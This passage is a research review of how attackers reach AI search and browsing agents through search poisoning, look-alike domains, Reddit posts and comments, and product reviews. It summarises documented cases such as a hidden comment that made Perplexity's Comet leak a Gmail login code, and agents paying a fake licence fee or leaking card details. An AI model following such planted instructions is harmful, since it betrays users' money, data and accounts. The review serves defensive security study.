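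These retrieval rates don't carry over to public search engines. Chang and colleagues put the malicious document straight into the collection, whereas a search engine must first find a web page and select it for indexing. Their systems ranked documents by similarity alone, while search engines also consider a site's authority and how recent a page is. An attacker can get similarity scores from an embedding model for as many queries as they can pay for, but search engines don't publish such scores. Chang and colleagues also didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results.

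Their results apply more directly to company documents and email archives. They may also matter on the web after an agent retrieves a page, since agents like OmniThink use embeddings to decide which passages to keep.

### Is contributed content the more realistic threat?

Zhang and colleagues call user content a "realistic attack vector" because attackers can write on pages that agents already read. The argument that user content is a more realistic threat than attacker-owned pages depends on five premises.

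1. Agents keep retrieving the same pages. For each of the three open-source agents, Zhang and colleagues found recurring pages with user content in at least 10 of 11 groups of related questions. But they chose topics where users were likely to seek advice from forums, and they didn't test whether the pages recurred over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated queries after two months, only 18% of the pages that AI Overviews retrieved were common to both runs, against 45% for ordinary Google search. A few pages could still persist despite that turnover, but an attacker would have to find them.

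2. Outsiders can write on many of those pages. User-content platforms supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the three agents retrieved. However, these agents used ordinary Google results, which differ from those of commercial AI products. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Reddit appeared for 42% of queries in ordinary Google results but only 7% in AI Overviews. Only 0.4% of the citations in OpenAI Deep Research's reports went to user-content platforms, though it may have read pages it didn't cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that government sites received 33% of the citations among the 25 domains that AI search engines cited most, and a stranger can't usually edit those.

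3. The planted text stays up long enough. Nobody in this debate has good numbers for this, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure it. After they released a draft of their paper, some forums on medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed their moderation. On the other hand, one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undetected for over a decade. Survival probably depends more on how closely people watch a page than on which platform hosts it.

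4. An agent that retrieves the page reads the planted text. This is the weakest premise for long forum threads, because an agent may receive only a snippet or a few selected passages. It is more plausible for a short page, or for an edit near the top of a wiki article.

5. Agents seldom read an attacker's own page. A new site has no reputation and must compete with established ones, but AI search looks further down the rankings than most people do. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains AI Overviews consulted were outside the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were outside the top hundred. Most were still established sites, since 85% were among the million most visited. That leaves 15% from less-visited domains, where a new attacker-owned site would fall, and search poisoning campaigns show that attackers can get their pages ranked.

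Together, the premises make a good case for contributed content when the attacker wants to promote something, users look for advice in forums, and the agent reads those forums. Promotion also needs little text. Zhang and colleagues' snippet attacks used about 13 words.

Other attacks need longer text. For the tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan chose only places that arbitrary attackers could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. Unlike an attacker's own page, many comment boxes limit the length of text.

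## Search ranking and links as routes to attacker-owned pages

An attacker's own page can hold as much text as an agent will read, but the agent has to open it first, and nobody reputable vouches for it. The table lists the main ways an agent reaches such a page.

| Route | What the attacker has to do | What the attacker then waits for |
|---|---|---|
| High rank for a common query | Outrank established sites, and keep doing so | Very little, since many people ask |
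| High rank for a rare query | Publish a page that matches the words | Somebody asking about that subject |
| Look-alike domain | Register a name close to a known one and copy the site's design | A search, a link or a typing mistake that leads there |
| Link in a post or message | Get the link onto a page that agents read | An agent that reads the post and follows the link |
| Address supplied by the user | Put the address where the user will find it | The user asking an agent to open it |

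Ranking well for a common query takes the most work, because established sites compete for the same few top results. A page on an obscure subject may take less than an hour to write, and then the attacker only has to wait. Attackers can also combine routes. A look-alike domain still needs a search ranking or a link to bring visitors, and a link in a forum post can lead to a page that no search engine has indexed.

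### Rare queries and common ones

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest he had made up. The site gets little traffic, but according to his interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search-trend data for the subject was a flat line, which made the subject easy to dominate.

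Germain's page contained false claims but no instructions to an AI, so it was deception rather than prompt injection. A page with an injection would still have to reach the AI by the same route.

Katie Notopoulos, a rival reporter at Business Insider, then published a page that put her at the top, but it failed to displace Germain. He thinks it failed because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. Nobody tested that explanation, but it fits the idea that a new page does best without competition.

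In *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, researchers at the security firm Tenable used the same kind of gap to plant a real injection. They built websites on niche subjects, including one about their own team under the name LLM Ninjas. When they asked ChatGPT about the team, it used the site as a source. They expected that Bing, which supplies part of ChatGPT's search index, would be less likely to index a page containing only a prompt, so they used cloaking to show the instructions only to OpenAI's page-reading system. Once OpenAI's crawler had indexed the change, an ordinary question about the team triggered the injection.

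Tenable also planted instructions in the comments of test blogs it had set up, and ChatGPT followed them when asked to summarise a post. The user had to name the page for this attack to work, whereas with the niche site they only had to ask about its subject. But many people ask for summaries of popular blogs, and few had reason to ask about the LLM Ninjas. Tenable shows that both attacks worked but doesn't give success rates. It did most of the research on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. It has since worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws.

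Agents can also turn a common question into a rare query by themselves. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Almost all the systems' queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words, compared with the two to four that people typically type. When a system searched in several rounds, its later queries were more specific, with exact dates, places and names, and took more of their words from earlier results.

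A broad question about fridges could therefore end in a search for one particular fridge, for which few pages compete. If an early result mentioned a product the attacker had invented, the attacker might own every page that matched the next search. The product would also be missing from the language model's training data, so the model would have to search or answer that it had no information. Models may not search at all when the subject is familiar. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

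Unknown sites have more trouble ranking for common queries, but commercial queries may be an exception. Germain mentions a study in which people looked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. He doesn't name the study, and many of those companies presumably run established sites. He also found companies influencing AI answers about health and personal finance in similar ways.

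### Which results agents use

Even when a search returns the attacker's page, the agent may use other results instead. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT received an average of 43 results per user request, Grok 41, Claude 17 and DeepSeek 14. Many may have reached the model only as snippets. Tenable found that ChatGPT answers from snippets when it can, and opens pages when the snippets don't contain enough information.

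The search engines behind these products favour different sites. Ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both lists but were absent from Claude's results. An attacker who relies on a Reddit post to carry a link could therefore reach ChatGPT and Grok through search, but not Claude. Most results still came from outside the top ten domains. The same was true in Kirsten and colleagues' study of AI Overviews, which often used sites far down the ordinary Google rankings.

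All four products tended to cite the more popular domains among their search results. Amani and colleagues describe these domains as more authoritative, though they measured popularity. This preference makes a new site less likely to be cited, but the site's claims may still appear in the answer. Between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by results that the answer didn't cite, so a user who checked every citation would miss those sources.

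Rank may also affect which result an agent believes. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about fictional people and events. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral document. The agent could make three tool calls, each to search or to open a document. The researchers then swapped the positions of the right and wrong documents and compared the answers.

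Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase was 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The smallest increase was 7.6 points, for GLM-5, which refused to choose an answer in 89% of its trials. Too many responses were missing to tell whether the same was true of the tenth model, Claude Fable 5.

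Opus 5 and MiniMax failed in different ways when the wrong document came first. Opus 5 opened the right document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. An attacker's page that ranks first could benefit because the agent stops reading before it opens a correct page, or because the agent gives more weight to what it read earlier.

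Order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models when Xiao and Yu put the full text of every document in the prompt. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found little position bias in most models when they chose from a randomly ordered list, and more in humans. Order probably matters most when an agent has to decide what to open. But the documents in Xiao and Yu's search test were only about 17 words long, the snippets often revealed the answer, and with three tool calls the models could do little checking. A deep-research agent with dozens of calls may be much less sensitive to order.

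The name of a source can also affect which items agents choose. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied items that agents found through live web search and that satisfied the user's request equally well. It swapped the displayed sources without changing the content, to isolate the effect of the name, and describes agents as favouring some items based on their source. If agents favour familiar names, an unknown domain would be at a disadvantage, which an attacker can try to avoid by borrowing a familiar name.

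### Search poisoning and look-alike domains

Search poisoning means manipulating a search engine so that a malicious page ranks highly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security firm Zscaler in mid-2026, describes two campaigns that combined search poisoning with prompt injection.

One campaign used a fake documentation page for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attacker filled the page's code with keywords about the library, package installation and error messages so that the page would rank in searches for those subjects. On the page, the attacker claimed that developers needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and used off-screen text and JSON-LD to instruct AI agents to buy the key by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key.

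The attacker invented the library's name, so no other pages compete for it in search results, but people will only search for it if they have already seen it somewhere. General searches about Python errors are far more common, but for those the page has to compete with all of the Python community's documentation. The keywords suggest that the attacker wanted visitors from both kinds of search.

Human visitors also saw a request for payment, so the scam didn't depend entirely on agents. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars would stay within the spending limit a user typically sets for an agent.

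To test the page, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 (90B) and Llama 3.3 (70B). The agent had no spending limit and nobody had to approve its payments, so an agent with normal controls should be safer. Zscaler reports one outcome per model, so a model that pays one time in ten could easily be among the 22 that didn't pay.

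The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The metadata of its site, debank.auction, falsely named the real debank.com as the publisher. Hidden text told AI systems that the site was DeBank's verified address and that they should rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and "Is DeBank safe?"

For this site Zscaler gave the same 26 models the text of web pages and asked which addresses they could trust for DeBank.

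| Pages the model received | Models that judged the fake site legitimate |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine DeBank site | None |
| The fake site and other sources, without the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler concludes that a known-good reference makes models harder to fool. That is plausible, but the difference between none and one out of 26 is too small to show it. The question also included a warning that some of the addresses might be untrustworthy, which a user who wants to log in to DeBank would not give.

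Zscaler supplied the pages itself in the DeBank test, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would find the fake site. A search for DeBank by name would normally return the genuine site as well, so the agent could compare the two, which worked in the test. The fake site may have a better chance of deceiving the agent in searches like "Is DeBank safe?", where the other results could be reviews and news articles instead of DeBank's own pages.

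### Links from trusted platforms

An attacker can avoid competing for search rank by putting a link on a page that agents already read. The post needs only a sentence and an address, so a platform's length limit hardly matters. The long instructions sit on the attacker's own page, where the platform's moderators can't delete them. The chance that the agent reads that page is then:

Pr[agent reads the attacker's page] = Pr[agent reads the post] × Pr[agent follows the link | agent has read the post]

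Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, demonstrated this on Computer Use, an early Anthropic agent that operated a computer. They invented a German "AI-enhanced" refrigerator, built a convincing website for it, had Google index the site, and advertised the fridge in several Reddit posts. They chose an obscure product so that search engines would find the posts without their having to flood busy forums. In their main test, the post contained instructions for the agent to visit the website, which had a form for entering personal details.

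After landing on the Reddit post, the agent gave away details such as the user's credit card number and address in 10 out of 10 trials. In similar tests, it downloaded and ran an untrusted file and emailed the user's contacts asking for money or card details, each in 10 out of 10 trials. The posts that worked best were the simplest, with no pictures and hardly any reason for the agent to follow the link. Li and colleagues tested the chain from the initial search onwards, but counted successes only after the agent reached the post. Their figures therefore leave out the probability that the agent reaches the post, which is the first factor in the formula and for most real attackers would be the smallest.

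When the researchers gave the agent the website's address directly, the attack on the card details failed in all 10 trials. They conclude that the attack depended on the agent's trust in established platforms. But the post may also have mattered because it told the agent that the user's request required a visit to the site. An agent given only the address never read that statement. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by putting the same post on an unknown site.

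These results are from February 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents would fail. But the route still worked in August 2026, when researchers from Zenity demonstrated it on OpenAI's Atlas browser at the Black Hat security conference. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment in the thread sent the agent to a page that Zenity controlled, and the instructions there led to the WhatsApp messages described earlier. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* doesn't mention a comment and reports that the newsletter link itself led to the malicious page.

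Zenity calls the technique "intent collision". The attacker words the instructions to blend with the user's request, so the agent treats a visit to the attacker's page as a step in its task. When the user wants the agent to follow a link and sign up for a newsletter, it is difficult to block that step without breaking the feature. The researchers say that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products they tested and that others were easier to compromise. Neither account gives a success rate.

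Criminals have started to use trusted platforms too. Zscaler traced the fake Python library to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a similar site. The advertised projects included a sneaker-stock monitor, a restaurant-booking tool and an image downloader, all of which a user might ask a coding agent to find or build. An agent that found one of these repositories could follow its link to the attacker's site without another search.

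### Addresses the user supplies

An attacker can persuade a user to give the agent the address of the attacker's page, for example by emailing a link to an article worth summarising. The agent then opens the page at the user's request, so the attacker needs neither a search ranking nor a post that the agent will find. Li and colleagues' 10 failed attacks by this route are mildly reassuring, but they involved only one old agent and one website.

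A link can also contain the prompt that sends an assistant to an attacker's page. ChatGPT used to accept a prompt in its own web address and submit it as soon as the page opened. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes how one click on such a link could make ChatGPT summarise a malicious site. Tenable reported the flaw in April 2025, and OpenAI added protections against automatic submission.

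### What vendors check

Search companies can keep a malicious page out of their index or rank it too low for an agent to see. Most public evidence on how well this works is of individual failures. Tenable's cloaked site got into the index, Zscaler found the fake library page ranking well, and Germain's page appeared in the answers within a day. Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about such manipulation and were working on it. Tenable argues that AI companies rely on ranking signals to decide which sources to trust, although nobody designed those signals as a security barrier.

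OpenAI also checks most links before ChatGPT shows them. The check uses the domain, the rest of the address and the conversation so far, and ChatGPT leaves out any link that fails. This can stop a user from clicking on a phishing site or a link from carrying private data to an attacker, but it doesn't prevent the model from reading a malicious page. Tenable got past the check because it always approved addresses on Bing's domain, including some that redirected visitors to other sites. OpenAI has since improved the check.

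OpenAI planned to close the Atlas browser on August 9, 2026, and says the protections it added there now also cover browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. But SecurityWeek describes Zenity's findings as unpatched, because the attack relies on the agent's ability to read one site and act on another.

Li and colleagues recommend limiting agents to a list of approved domains and asking the user to confirm before the agent opens a new one. These controls would have stopped their agent from opening the fridge website, though it could still have read the Reddit post. They would also keep a search agent away from most small, legitimate sites, or interrupt the user every time the agent tried to open one.

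## Posts and comments on pages that already rank well

An agent limited to approved domains can still read whatever strangers have posted there. Search engines rank whole pages, so a comment added today to a popular thread shares the ranking that the thread built up over several years. The attacker only has to wait for the search engine to crawl the page again. A new post also benefits from the forum's reputation, but it has its own address and no history, and it competes with older threads on the same subject.

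Old threads are also more predictable for an attacker, who can check how often one appears in related searches but can't tell how a new post will rank until it is indexed. AI search products do cite old threads. *The data on Reddit and AI search*, published by the marketing company Profound, reports that the average Reddit post cited by AI products in 2025 was a year old, and that 4% dated from 2019 or earlier. *We Analyzed 248K Reddit Posts* (Loktionova, 2025), a study for Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, found an average age of about 900 days. The averages may differ so much because the companies tracked different prompts and products. Both measure the age of the original post, so they don't show how often agents pick up comments added later. Some communities also close old threads to new comments.

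ChatGPT sometimes searches for old threads. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* describes a question about selling on the marketplace Whatnot, for which ChatGPT searched one subreddit (a community on Reddit) by name and accepted threads up to ten years old. Reddit supplied 48 of the 71 results and six of the eight citations. The article covers only four queries from one account.

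### The Cornell Tech experiments

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested whether an attacker could exploit such threads without knowing exactly what users would ask. They gave 176 questions in 11 topic groups to three open-source deep-research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The questions included how to cancel Xfinity internet service, where to have brunch in Detroit, and which cryptocurrency to buy.

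User-content platforms supplied 17% to 23% of retrieved pages, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. For commercial agents, only the citations were visible. User content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Gemini cited one YouTube video, about cancelling Xfinity, 19 times. These counts understate how much of the material outsiders can write, because they cover only eight large platforms and omit smaller forums, such as Xfinity's own, that some of the agents also cited.

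The attacker first finds pages with user-generated content that keep appearing in searches on a topic. They then write a short recommendation that suits the whole topic and blends in with the host page. Finally, they post it as a comment or an edit. The researchers simulated this last step instead of posting to live pages, because fake recommendations there could have misled people.

In one test, a 12-word sentence in a Reddit thread praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread. The sentence gave Co-STORM no instruction, so this was deception rather than prompt injection.

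Each cell in the table is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate after exposure, which gives the share of all reports that mentioned the product. The figures are rounded.

| Where the text went | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippet of one page | 61% × 51% = 31% | 76% × 49% = 37% | 57% × 38% = 22% |
| Snippets of three pages | 66% × 62% = 41% | 88% × 52% = 46% | 79% × 42% = 33% |
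| Snippets from a whole subreddit or forum section | 67% × 61% = 41% | 90% × 57% = 51% | 86% × 23% = 20% |
| Full text of three threads | 36% × 53% = 19% | 76% × 41% = 31% | 62% × 30% = 18% |

The paper's headline figure of 38% to 51%, the second number in the first row, is the share of reports that mentioned the product in runs where the agent received the planted text. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. The abstract wrongly describes the headline figure as the share of all generated reports that cited the attacker's content. The paper's introduction and Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* describe it correctly. The 30% to 53% in the abstract comes from the last row, where the researchers poisoned three full threads, and it also counts mentions after exposure. The abstract calls it the citation rate for poisoning an entire subreddit.

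In the full-thread test, the researchers added about 130 words to threads that were typically about 1,000 words long. They compared the results with the one-page snippet test and found little change for Co-STORM. The three-page snippet test is a fairer comparison because the full-thread test also targeted three pages. The mention rate after exposure was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in that test for every agent, even though the planted text was ten times as long. Genuine comments around the planted text therefore seem to weaken its effect slightly.

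The exposure rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The researchers chose each target after watching which pages the agent retrieved for the same questions, whereas a real attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches. However, the researchers always put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, and a reply under the top comment would appear higher.

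Results also varied by topic. In the one-page test, STORM mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company every time it received the text, but never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. None of the agents retrieved the target page for weight-loss supplements. Most topics had only 11 questions, so the rates for single topics are rough. Co-STORM's rate for 13-word texts about cancelling Xfinity was 41% in the main test and 72% in a separate test of text length, so wording or chance can evidently shift these figures a lot.

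The researchers later ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and experimental drugs. It received the planted text for 21.5% of them and mentioned the fictional compound in 10% of all reports. When it received the text, it mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, close to its rate in the main test. The attack did worse overall because the questions were more varied and fewer of them led to a poisoned snippet.

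### Three kinds of defence

The simplest defence is to ignore content posted by users. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms, Co-STORM used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. An automated grader's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers say that blocking degrades the reports and argue that neither measure captures what forums add, such as first-hand experience. That is plausible, but they would need human readers to show it. An attacker could also still post on smaller forums.

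A second defence is to filter what the agent retrieves. One common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and can catch garbled text that an attacker has optimised by machine. The planted recommendations were more fluent than genuine comments, so this filter would have removed the genuine ones first. The best of three such detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

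An LLM could instead check retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user content would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They give no detection rate for such a check, so it's unclear whether it would catch enough manipulation to justify the extra calls.

The third defence checks the finished report for signs of manipulation. Poisoned reports resembled clean reports on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions resembled each other. The researchers conclude that filtering outputs is ineffective, but the attack changes only a sentence or two, so the poisoned reports were almost certain to score as more similar. The similarity between two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. A real defender also wouldn't normally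 have a clean report for comparison.

### The Reddit comment that hijacked Comet

Comments can also carry instructions, as Brave showed in an August 2025 demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser. The user opened a Reddit thread and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions in the comment.

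Without any action from the user after the first click, the agent obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code from their Gmail, then posted both as a reply to the comment. This let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

The user had already opened the thread, so this attack didn't depend on an agent's search. An attacker using this route needs a thread that many people visit, and a high search ranking also helps bring in visitors. Brave showed that the attack worked but gave no success rate, and as a competitor it had a commercial interest in the result.

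Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. Further tests on August 13 suggested the problem was solved, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and reported it again.

Sahib, who co-wrote Brave's report, says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave later disclosed several more flaws of this kind and that OpenAI adopted several of the report's recommendations in Atlas. But according to SecurityWeek, Zenity's attack on Atlas a year later also began with a comment.

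### How often AI search cites Reddit

Most citation figures come from companies that sell software or advice to brands that want to appear in AI answers. These companies benefit if clients think citations matter, and each tracks its own set of prompts. In March 2026, Peec AI's *Reddit in AI search* ranked Reddit first or second among cited sites on every AI product it tested, but that changed in August.

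Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported the fall using data from the tracking company Promptwatch. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* gives figures from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) and Meltwater's *AI search visibility report* (2026) give those vendors' own counts.

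| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure for Reddit | Later figure for Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptwatch, in Axios | Share of ChatGPT Search citations | 3.83% (July 18 to August 7) | 0.52% (mid-August) |
| Brandlight | Share of ChatGPT citations | 1.94% (August 9) | 0.21% (August 16) |
| Ahrefs, in Search Engine Journal | US ChatGPT answers that cite Reddit | 19.1% (March) | 2.3% (September) |
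| Meltwater | Share of citations across eight AI products | 1.43% (first half of October) | 1.32% (second half of October) |

Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection might explain some of the fall. That now looks less likely, since Brandlight and Ahrefs also found large falls. Nobody has established the cause. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* notes that Reddit's share also collapsed in September 2025, which one analyst attributed to a change in how Google delivers search results. Reddit's share had recovered by early 2026, so the latest fall may not last either.

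The fall was also mostly confined to ChatGPT. Reddit's share in Google's two AI search products moved by less than 7% in Brandlight's data, and Meltwater put it at around 3% in October. In the same month, Reddit's share of Gemini's citations dropped from 4.0% to 1.1%, while its share of Perplexity's rose. Claude cited Wikipedia more than any other site and didn't cite Reddit at all. The chance that an AI product will cite a comment an attacker plants on Reddit therefore varies by product and can change within a week.

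YouTube was the most-cited site in Meltwater's count, ahead of Reddit and Facebook. The agents in the Cornell Tech study used only the text of YouTube pages, such as titles, descriptions and any comments they received.

Citation shares also don't count pages that an AI reads but doesn't cite. In one example from Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT retrieved 221 results for a question about customer-chat software. Reddit supplied 84 of them, and ChatGPT cited none of those 84. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those threads influenced the answer. However, Ahrefs found that ChatGPT searched the web for only 14.4% of its responses to free, logged-out users.

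### Moderators, votes and blocked crawlers

Companies already plant promotional posts for AI systems to find. The moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in late May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes a post in which the moderators said companies were using the subreddit to influence AI search.

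Zhang and colleagues describe such changes as a response to the publicity around their draft. That is doubtful in this case, because 404 Media covered the ban about a week before it covered the study, and the moderators gave the spam as their reason.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an example from a moderator. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about their cholesterol. After the thread attracted comments, the poster edited in a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's creators were responsible for the thread and used bots to write some of the comments. The thread was eventually deleted, but a moderator who checked only the original post would have found no link.

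Short recommendations are harder to police than edited links. Zhang told 404 Media that real users recommend restaurants too, and that a moderator can't ban a comment just because it might poison an LLM. One moderator quoted in Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* called much of the work "pattern recognition", which risks penalising genuine users. Reddit told 404 Media that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

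Reddit's controls catch many fake accounts. Researchers tried to use 34 AI-run accounts in an experiment on one subreddit, without telling its members. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. The other 13 kept posting, and the moderators counted about 1,700 comments in all. An attacker who needs only one comment to stay up could accept losing that many accounts.

Votes may be a stronger barrier than moderation, at least on Reddit's own search product. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times each. The system strongly favoured prominent comments and direct replies to the original post. A late comment on an old thread would probably do badly, because few readers are left to vote for it. An advertising style might help it, since the system also preferred formal, directive language to personal experience.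 But the system retrieved different threads from run to run, so even a prominent comment wouldn't reach every user who asked the same question.

Loktionova finds that 80% of the cited posts had fewer than 20 upvotes, which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues by suggesting that engagement hardly matters. But she counts votes on the posts that start threads, whereas they compare comments within a thread. She also gives no figures for posts that the AI products didn't cite. If most Reddit posts get fewer than 20 upvotes, her figure is little evidence of whether votes help.

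Reddit collapses unpopular comments and long reply chains, which hides them from most human readers but not necessarily from an agent. Comet read the text behind a spoiler tag without clicking on it, but an agent that works from screenshots would have to open the comment first.

Reddit also tells crawlers in general not to access its pages, which normally limits the three open-source agents to search snippets. But Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) notes that Reddit has licensing deals with OpenAI and Google, so the block doesn't keep its content out of their products. The block also doesn't stop a browser agent such as Comet, which reads the thread the user has already opened.

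## Reviews and listings read by shopping agents

When Zhang and colleagues blocked the large user-content platforms, their research agent still wrote reports that scored almost as well. A shopping agent can't ignore outsiders' text so easily. If a user wants walking boots that run true to size, the agent finds out about fit from customer reviews, and about material and weight from the seller's listing. The reviewers and the seller may all have a stake in the sale, but without their text the agent would have little to compare.

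For some purchases, an agent can read less of this text. To reorder a printer cartridge, it needs only the model number and the price. It could also judge products by their average star rating without reading reviews, but reviewers determine that rating too.

An attacker who wants to affect sales of a kettle knows which pages agents comparing kettles will open, so they have less to guess than an attacker posting a forum comment. But the agents may not read everything on those pages. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that most of the agents it tested preferred deciding quickly to gathering more information, for example by scrolling. An agent usually reads a listing's title and price before it opens anything, because they appear in the shop's search results, but it may not reach a review far down the product page.

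### Reviewers and sellers

A reviewer can post on a rival's or an ally's product page. Other reviews may contradict that review, but it looks like the opinion of someone with nothing to sell.

A seller writes all of its own listing but can write on a rival's page only by posing as a customer. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests agents on sites whose incentives conflict with the user's, notes that the platform, not the seller, decides the default order, the recommended products and the badges.

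Sellers without a known brand are at a large disadvantage. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave an LLM sets of ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The model recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, whereas a model with no brand preference would have picked it about 10% of the time. An unknown seller therefore has more to gain from manipulative text, but the text also has to overcome the model's preference for the known brand.

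### Purchasing experiments

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to measure what affects an agent's choice. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the positions, assigned badges at random, and varied prices, ratings and review counts. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has a score *U*, and the agent picks it with probability:

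Pr[agent picks *j*] = exp(*U*<sub>j</sub>) ÷ sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products

Anything that adds *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being picked by exp(*b*). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge added 1.897, multiplying the odds by about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its odds to about 6.7 to 9, a 42.6% chance. The table shows the estimated effect of three changes on a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

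| Change | Who controls it | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | The platform, for a fee | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | Reviewers | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | The platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A product's position also affected how often the models picked it. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. All three models preferred the top row but favoured different columns, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

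The rating result means fake reviews can work even if the agent never reads them. A product with 100 reviews averaging 4.4 stars needs only 20 more five-star reviews to reach 4.5. A product with 10,000 reviews would need 2,000, so fake reviews work best on products with few reviews.

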